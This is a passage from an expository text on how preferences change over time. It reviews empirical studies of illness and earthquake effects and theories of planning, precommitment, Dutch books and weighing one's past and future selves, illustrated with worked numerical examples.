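Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, studied state-dependent utility empirically by examining how illness affects the value of extra consumption. They used reports of well-being as a stand-in for utility and compared them with people's health and permanent income. The data came from the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey that follows elderly and near-elderly people over time. They didn't try to infer the effect of illness from insurance choices, which would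 also depend on how likely people thought they were to fall ill.

Suppose, for example, that healthy people with high incomes rate their well-being at 7 and healthy people with low incomes rate theirs at 6. When they fall ill, their ratings drop to 5.9 and 5 respectively. Illness has reduced the gap between the two groups from 1 to 0.9, so the extra income adds 10% less to well-being in illness than in health.

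Finkelstein and colleagues found that extra consumption was worth less to people as their health got worse. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 2% to 17%, relative to its value to the same person without any chronic disease. Most of their alternative analyses gave estimates inside that range.

This fall is much smaller than in the example of the self-employed woman, who valued money half as much when ill. With a fall of 2%, she would insure herself to have about $49,000 if ill, and with a fall of 17%, about $41,000, instead of $20,000. Illustrative calculations by Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that an effect of this size can still substantially change the best level of health insurance benefits and of saving over a lifetime.

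Changed beliefs probably don't explain this result. People in the survey reported how they felt, so the researchers didn't need to know how likely they thought future illness was. Someone with a new diagnosis might report lower well-being because she expects to die sooner, but that would explain the smaller gap only if this expectation upset richer people more than poorer people.

Changed circumstances are harder to rule out. If illness cost richer people more in lost earnings, their well-being would fall further even if each dollar were worth as much to them as before. This is less of a worry with older people, many of whom no longer work. Sick people may also use the rating scale differently. If they avoid high numbers, the gap between rich and poor would shrink in the ratings but not in actual well-being.

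Even if we accept the result, it fits more than one view of preference change. A sick woman may still love restaurant meals but be too ill to enjoy them, or she may have stopped caring about them. In both cases, extra money would benefit her less. We could learn more by following people who recovered, since a preference lost only because of illness should return with good health, but people seldom recover from chronic diseases.

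### Attitudes to risk after an earthquake

The 2011 earthquake in eastern Japan gave researchers a chance to measure the same people before and after a sudden event. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2018) used nationally representative surveys that had already been asking people about risk, and compared how answers changed among people who had experienced the earthquake at different intensities.

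Hanaoka and colleagues give the survey question in an online appendix. It describes a lottery with a 50% chance of winning 100,000 yen and asks people whether they would buy a ticket at various prices. On average, a ticket pays 50,000 yen, so someone who would pay at most 20,000 is less willing to take risks than someone who would pay up to 40,000.

Hanaoka and colleagues pointed out in a 2014 draft that previous researchers had questioned people only after a disaster. Without earlier answers to compare, they could mistake an existing difference between people for an effect of the disaster. If bold people are more willing to live near a fault line, for example, a survey after an earthquake will show more bold people where the shaking was worst, even if nobody has changed.

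Men who had experienced a stronger earthquake were more willing to take risks a year later, and the effect was almost as large after five years. Hanaoka and colleagues measured this willingness with a survey question about an imaginary lottery, but they also found that these men gambled more, which supports the survey answers. In a 2015 draft, they reported that the men also drank more. Women showed no such pattern in their attitudes to risk.

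A change in beliefs alone is unlikely to explain the men's answers after the earthquake. The question gives the odds, so a new view about the chance of winning shouldn't affect the answers. It also specifies that winners get the prize right away, so greater doubt about the future shouldn't matter either. The gambling is weaker evidence on this point, because a man who survived a disaster might come to believe he is lucky and bet more for that reason.

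The men's circumstances may have changed as well. Suppose a man values money by the logarithm of his savings. With 200,000 yen, he would pay up to about 43,800 yen for a ticket. If the earthquake cost him half his savings, he would pay only about 38,200, so the loss would make him act more cautiously, which is the opposite of what the researchers found. But a man who needed a lump sum to repair his roof, or who received generous compensation, might become keener on the lottery.

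Two of the findings count against such explanations. An urgent need for repairs would probably have passed within five years. And if a household gained or lost money, we would expect the wife's answers to change as well as the husband's, unless they kept separate finances or had different responsibilities. A lasting change in the men's attitude to risk therefore remains a plausible explanation. A defender of the state-dependent view could still explain it, as with the cautious Mr Smith, by a disposition the men had always had.

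It is also unclear how far the result applies to other events. In a 2015 review of research on the stability of people's preferences, the economists Chuang and Schechter found widely conflicting results in studies of natural disasters and civil wars. Some of the disagreement may come from questioning people only after the event, and some from differences between the events. An earthquake that destroys a family's savings and one that only frightens them could easily push people's answers in opposite directions.

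## How to choose before a foreseen change

People can often see a change of preference coming. Suppose it is noon, there is an even chance of rain by three, and a friend wants to know now whether the woman will come for a walk then. With the earlier utilities of 2 for a sunny walk, 1 for staying in and 0 for a wet walk, promising to go has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the same as promising to stay in. If she waits, she will go out in dry weather and stay in if it rains, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. She should put off her answer unless annoying her friend would lower her utility by more than 0.5.

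If the chance of rain is p, waiting is worth 2 − p, and the better of the two promises is worth the larger of 2 − 2p and 1. So she gains p by waiting if p is below 1/2, and 1 − p otherwise. The gain is largest when p is 1/2 and only 0.1 when the chance of rain is 10%.

The state-dependent view uses the same numbers and leads to the same advice. The economist David Kreps studied this preference for flexibility in 1979. His agent picks a menu now and an item from it later. She finds the best item on the menu for each taste she might turn out to have and adds up what these items are worth, so an extra item can never make a menu worse for her.

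### When the ranking will reverse

Another woman is about to rent a room in a lively town for a year, after which she will buy a flat and settle down. She now values settling in the lively town at 2 and in a quiet town at 1, but she knows that a year in the lively town will reverse these values. She can sign for a flat in the lively town today, or wait and choose after the year. If she waits, she will choose the quiet town.

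| | Worth by today's ranking | Worth by next year's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sign now for the lively town | 2 | 1 |
| Wait, then choose the quiet town | 1 | 2 |

Today's ranking implies that she should be willing to give up as much as 1 to remove a choice that the walker would have given something up to keep.

On the fixed-ranking view, what she says about herself is hard to make sense of, because she would prefer the quiet town today if she already knew what the year would teach her. On the state-dependent view, a flat in the lively town is worth only 1 to someone who is tired of noise, and she will be tired of noise when she lives there, so she should count it as 1 now and wait. On the changed-ranking view, she has two rankings that recommend different acts, and she needs a further reason to follow one of them.

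This makes it risky to write a change of taste into the state, though a modeler can always do so. Suppose she is keen to sign today although she fully expects to tire of the noise. Then a flat in the lively town is not worth 1 to her today, even assuming she will tire of the noise. A modeler who assigns it that value is using the values she will have next year in place of the ones she has today.

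The state-dependent description is right for some changes of taste. A shopper who expects to be tired of brand A mustard by spring should buy only what she will eat before then. She buys mustard to enjoy it, so a jar she won't enjoy is worth little to her even today. But a man who gave up bacon because he cares about pigs may expect to stop caring if he moves in with friends who eat meat. He wants the pigs to live whether or not he still cares about them next year, so he has a reason to resist his later ranking.

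### Following, planning and binding

An agent is dynamically consistent if she will still want to carry out her plan in every situation it covers. The walker meets this condition because her plan at noon was to stay in if it rained. The woman in the lively town doesn't, because her best plan today is to buy a flat there next year, and by then she won't want to. According to Shefrin (2025), economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time, for example by putting a job off until tomorrow and then putting it off again.

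Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, explained such reversals by how people discount the future. In his model, a person weights each future experience by how far off it is. Suppose the person who has to clean the gutters would need 10 units of effort to do it on Friday and 12 on Saturday. Effort today has a weight of 1, effort tomorrow has a weight of 0.7, and each further day multiplies the weight by 0.9. On Wednesday, Friday's job counts as 0.63 × 10 = 6.3 and Saturday's as 0.567 × 12, or about 6.8, so she plans to do it on Friday. When Friday comes, doing it that day counts as 10 and doing it on Saturday counts as 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so she puts it off.

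Strotz proved that people in his model can count on keeping to their plans only if the weight they give a future day falls by the same proportion with each day of delay. If each day counted 0.9 times as much as the day before, Saturday's job would always seem 8% worse than Friday's, however soon the two days were.

An agent who can't count on this can proceed in several ways. Suppose that in June a student would most like to smoke at parties this summer and then stop. She values that at 3, never starting at 2, and smoking for the rest of her life at 1. She knows that by September she will prefer to keep smoking.

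She could act on whichever ranking she holds at the time. In June she would start, meaning to stop, and in September she would carry on, so she would end up with the result she now ranks worst. Strotz uses the word "spendthrifts" for people who fail to foresee this problem with their money.

Alternatively, she could plan around her later ranking. Strotz calls this consistent planning, which means choosing the best of the plans that she will actually follow. Working backwards from September, she sees that she won't stop once she has started, so her choice in June is between smoking for life and never starting, and she doesn't start.

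Or she could bind herself, which Strotz calls precommitment. She might give a friend a large sum, which the friend keeps if she is still smoking in September. If this works and its downside for her is less than 1, she does better by June's ranking than if she had never started. Strotz chose to have his salary spread over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He expects people to regret binding themselves, at least for a while, because they only need to do it if they will later want to break the plan.

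He thinks people would do this more often if they weren't unsure about their future tastes and opportunities. That uncertainty also makes them willing to give something up to keep options open. The woman moving to the lively town may have both motives. If there is a chance j that her job will end and make living there worth nothing to her, signing is worth 2(1 − j) by today's ranking, while waiting is still worth 1. She should sign only if j is below one half, however sure she is her tastes will change.

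In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond extended the analysis from discounting to agents who might rank their options in any way at each point of decision. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (2009), credits him with the most general treatment up to that time. Hammond also mentioned another policy, which Edward McClennen later developed and called resolute choice. A resolute student decides in June to stop in September, and does so without having a friend hold her money.

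Strotz would object that it isn't rational to keep to a plan just because it used to be the best one. But if the student can keep to her plan, she gets the same result as by binding herself and avoids any expense or trouble of the arrangement with her friend, which is better by both her June ranking and her September one. If she can't, she was never able to smoke for just one summer, and she should plan as Strotz recommends. Spohn adds that resolute choice makes sense only if the June student and the September student are the same person, since nobody can settle what someone else will decide just by making a resolution.

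### Can a dealer exploit the change?

The stamp collector with circular preferences lost money although her tastes stayed the same. An agent whose ranking is transitive at every moment can also lose money if the ranking changes. Suppose the woman in the lively town has a voucher for a flat in the quiet town, to use at the end of the year. Suppose also that one unit of utility is worth $10,000 to her. Today a dealer offers to swap the voucher for one for a flat in the lively town for $5,000, and she accepts because the swap is worth $10,000 to her. Just before she moves in, she prefers the quiet town, so she pays him another $5,000 to swap back. She now has her original voucher and $10,000 less, and the dealer could have predicted this from the start.

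A Dutch book is a set of trades that guarantees a loss. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* lists vulnerability to Dutch books as one of the problems that changing tastes cause, and finds that assuming people don't revise their plans can reduce this vulnerability.

The woman loses money because she follows each ranking in turn. If she plans ahead, she sees that she would later change the voucher back, so she turns down the first exchange. If she can bind herself not to change it back, she pays $5,000 once and gets the flat in the lively town. She will regret this next year, but she gains by today's ranking.

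The dealer can't do the same to the walker. Suppose there is a 10% chance of rain, and he sells her a place on a guided walk in exchange for her cinema ticket and a small fee. If it rains, she will pay another fee to get her ticket back and will have lost both fees. But if it stays dry, she has the sunny walk she wanted, so he can't be sure that she will lose.

A more complicated series of trades wouldn't help him, as long as she conditions on what she sees and her ranking stays fixed. Because she conditions, her current probabilities are the average of the ones she might have later. Each exchange she accepts leaves the expected utility of what she holds no lower than before, so at noon she can expect to finish at least as well off as she started. The trades therefore can't be guaranteed to lose her money regardless of the weather. The same argument works on the state-dependent view, provided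 she uses the same table of values all afternoon. If she were certain of rain at three, she wouldn't have paid for the walk.

So a foreseen change exposes an agent to a sure loss only if her ranking itself changes and she doesn't look ahead. This is a reason to look ahead, but it doesn't show that the woman is wrong to want the lively town today or will be wrong to want the quiet one next year.

### The holiday and the market

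Spohn argues that none of these policies can be right in general, because the usual way of describing such choices leaves something out. Economists draw a decision tree whose branches are the agent's acts and the chance events that follow. At each point where she has to choose, the tree also gives the probabilities and utilities she would have then. Spohn describes two choices that have the same tree.

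In one example, a person sees a gorgeous holiday for €3,000 in a brochure late in the evening, when the travel agency is closed. She can decide now to book in the morning and not reconsider, or she can sleep on it, with an even chance that she will no longer want to go.

In the other, a tourist is about to walk down a street full of hawkers. He thinks their goods aren't worth the €20 they ask, or even the €5 they might accept after bargaining. He can refuse to listen. If he listens, there is an even chance that they will talk him into wanting to buy.

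Each person gives a utility of 1 to the option they now prefer and 0 to the other, and these values would swap if they changed their mind.

| First step | Chance that the ranking reverses | Worth by today's ranking | Worth by the ranking at the time of the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold to the present preference | none | 1 | 1 |
| Leave it open to change | one half | 0.5 | 1 |

The table is the same for both people. Judged by today's ranking, both should hold to their present preference. Judged by the ranking they have when they finally choose, it makes no difference, since they get what they want either way. But Spohn thinks it is reasonable to sleep on the holiday decision and to ignore the hawkers, though he doesn't claim that either answer is objectively correct. If different answers are reasonable in the two cases, a rule that uses only the tree can't produce both.

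Spohn suggests that the missing information is whether the change would leave the person in a better or worse position to decide. The brochure's reader distrusts her excitement and expects to be more sober in the morning, while the tourist expects the hawkers to weaken his judgement. People can disagree about which position is better, and someone who has learned to listen to her rare moments of excitement might reasonably book. Strotz makes a similar judgement about saving. He would trust a person to divide her money among distant years, but would trust her less when one of those years is close.

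Spohn gives another pair of examples in which only beliefs change, but they are less convincing. A patient has an even chance of having a disease. Treatment has a utility of 2 if she has the disease and −2 if she doesn't, while going untreated has a utility of −10 if she has it and 2 if she doesn't. Without more information, she should take the treatment, because its expected utility is 0, compared with −4 for going untreated. A free test has a 50% chance of giving a definite answer. With the test, her expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so she should take the test.

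The same utilities apply to a traveller who has to decide when to go to the station for a train that leaves at either eight or eleven. He can write down both times tonight. If he doesn't, there is a 50% chance that he will forget one and wake up sure of the other. Spohn says that this choice has the same decision tree as the test, although the traveller should obviously write the times down.

But in Spohn's tree, a person who becomes certain is always right. This is true of the test, but the traveller might well forget the correct time. If he is equally likely to forget either time, there is a one-quarter chance that he will wake up sure of the later train, and going late has an expected utility of −4. So not writing the times down is worth 0.25 × (−4) = −1, compared with 0 for writing them down. With the right probabilities, ordinary expected utility gives the right advice. The holiday and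 market examples don't have this flaw, because the people in them change their tastes without becoming certain of anything.

Cadilhac and colleagues trace the problem to the tree having utilities only at the ends of its branches, so a person can't give any value to being someone who doesn't act on impulse. In their own model, which uses tables of conditional preferences, both people prefer to be reasonable. A reasonable person prefers to wait if they want to buy, and prefers not to listen if they don't.

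This gives the advice Spohn wanted, but only because the modeler put it in the tables. The model doesn't explain why it is reasonable to let a night's sleep change one's mind and unreasonable to let a hawker do it. We could also keep the tree and include impulsiveness in the outcomes, so that one becomes "a trinket, bought on impulse". Spohn accepts that a more detailed tree might separate his examples, but expects that someone could then construct new examples to defeat it.

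### Weighing the rankings together

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks a person should treat her past, present and future selves as a group. As Strohmaier and Messerli explain his proposal, she averages the utilities they assign to each option, giving some selves more weight than others. If the woman moving to the lively town gives next year's self a weight of w and today's self a weight of 1 − w, signing is worth 2(1 − w) + w = 2 − w and waiting is worth (1 − w) + 2w = 1 + w. She should wait if w is more than one half.

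Strohmaier and Messerli's own example includes a past self. Anne once dreamed of starting a family, now prefers to travel, and expects to prefer family life if she has a child. Each self assigns a value of 2 to the option she prefers and 1 to the other. With weights of 0.1 for the past, 0.6 for the present and 0.3 for the future, family life is worth 1.4 and travelling 1.6. But Anne may also think that she could come to value family life at 5. If she gives half of the future's weight to that possible self, family life is worth 1.85 and she should have the child.

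Pettigrew thinks she should give more weight to selves more closely connected to her present self, for instance by shared memories, beliefs and values. He also thinks she owes something to a past self whose sacrifices she now benefits from. He places few strict limits on the weights, and Strohmaier and Messerli worry that these limits may be too loose to settle a choice unless she brings in moral considerations.

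A more basic objection is that the average makes sense only if the utilities of different selves are on the same scale, and their preferences don't determine a common scale. Suppose the woman gives next year's self a weight of 0.3. Signing is then worth 1.7 and waiting 1.3, so she should sign. But we could represent next year's preferences equally well by 3 for the lively town and 6 for the quiet one, since this changes only the units. With these numbers, signing is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3 and waiting is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5, so she should wait.

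Strotz raised this difficulty in 1955, when he wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and that comparing their utilities is as hard as comparing those of different people. Pettigrew replies that comparing one's own selves is easier, because a person knows the minds of her past selves much better than anyone else's. This knowledge helps most when she looks back, although Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people often misremember how much they valued something. It helps less when she has to judge, before a change, how strongly she will feel after it.

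The difficulty doesn't arise if her taste is fixed and she is only unsure which town suits it. She might think there is a chance w that the quiet town is worth 2 to her and the lively one 1, and otherwise the reverse. The formulas are the same, but w is now a probability, and both sets of numbers are her own estimates of how much she would like each town.

Some philosophers would rather not average. Yoaav Isaacs holds that an agent should maximise expected utility by her present beliefs and utilities, so the woman should sign. Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests asking which ranking the woman would prefer to have. If she wants to become someone who loves quiet, she should wait. But that preference might change during the year too, and then she would have to choose between her present and future preferences about what to prefer.

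All of this advice assumes that she can at least roughly foresee her later ranking. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't do this for experiences such as becoming a parent, because nobody knows what it is like until it happens to them. Pettigrew answers that she can use other people's reports. If 40% of similar parents valued having children at 2 and 60% at 4, she could start with an expected value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. This assumes that those parents really are similar to her and, again, that their utilities are on the same scale as hers.

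### When the world causes the change

The noise of the town will change the woman's ranking, whether or not she wants it to. She could instead have tried to change it herself, say by spending the year learning to enjoy solitude. As Strohmaier and Messerli report the philosopher Jon Elster's view, a person who adapts her preferences without meaning to has only undergone a causal process, but she can change them rationally by deliberately shaping her character.

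The cause of the reversal doesn't change how much signing or waiting is worth by either ranking, however, and the dealer could make the same $10,000. The cause also doesn't determine which ranking she should trust. The brochure's reader doesn't plan to lose her enthusiasm overnight, but she may trust her judgement more in the morning. The man who gave up bacon might train himself to stop caring about pigs so that he could enjoy bacon again, but planning the change would give him no better reason to trust his later ranking.

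The cause matters more if the person can avoid it. The walker can't stop the rain, but the tourist can take another street, and the woman could rent somewhere else for the year. The tourist and the woman can therefore choose whether to change, as well as what to do about the change.

Whether to wait also depends on whether the event will change the options themselves. A woman who could sign for a flat in a lively town today should wait if a new motorway might make the town much noisier by next year, because the flat might turn out to be a worse one. But if the town will stay the same and she will only lose patience with it, waiting won't tell her anything new about the flat.
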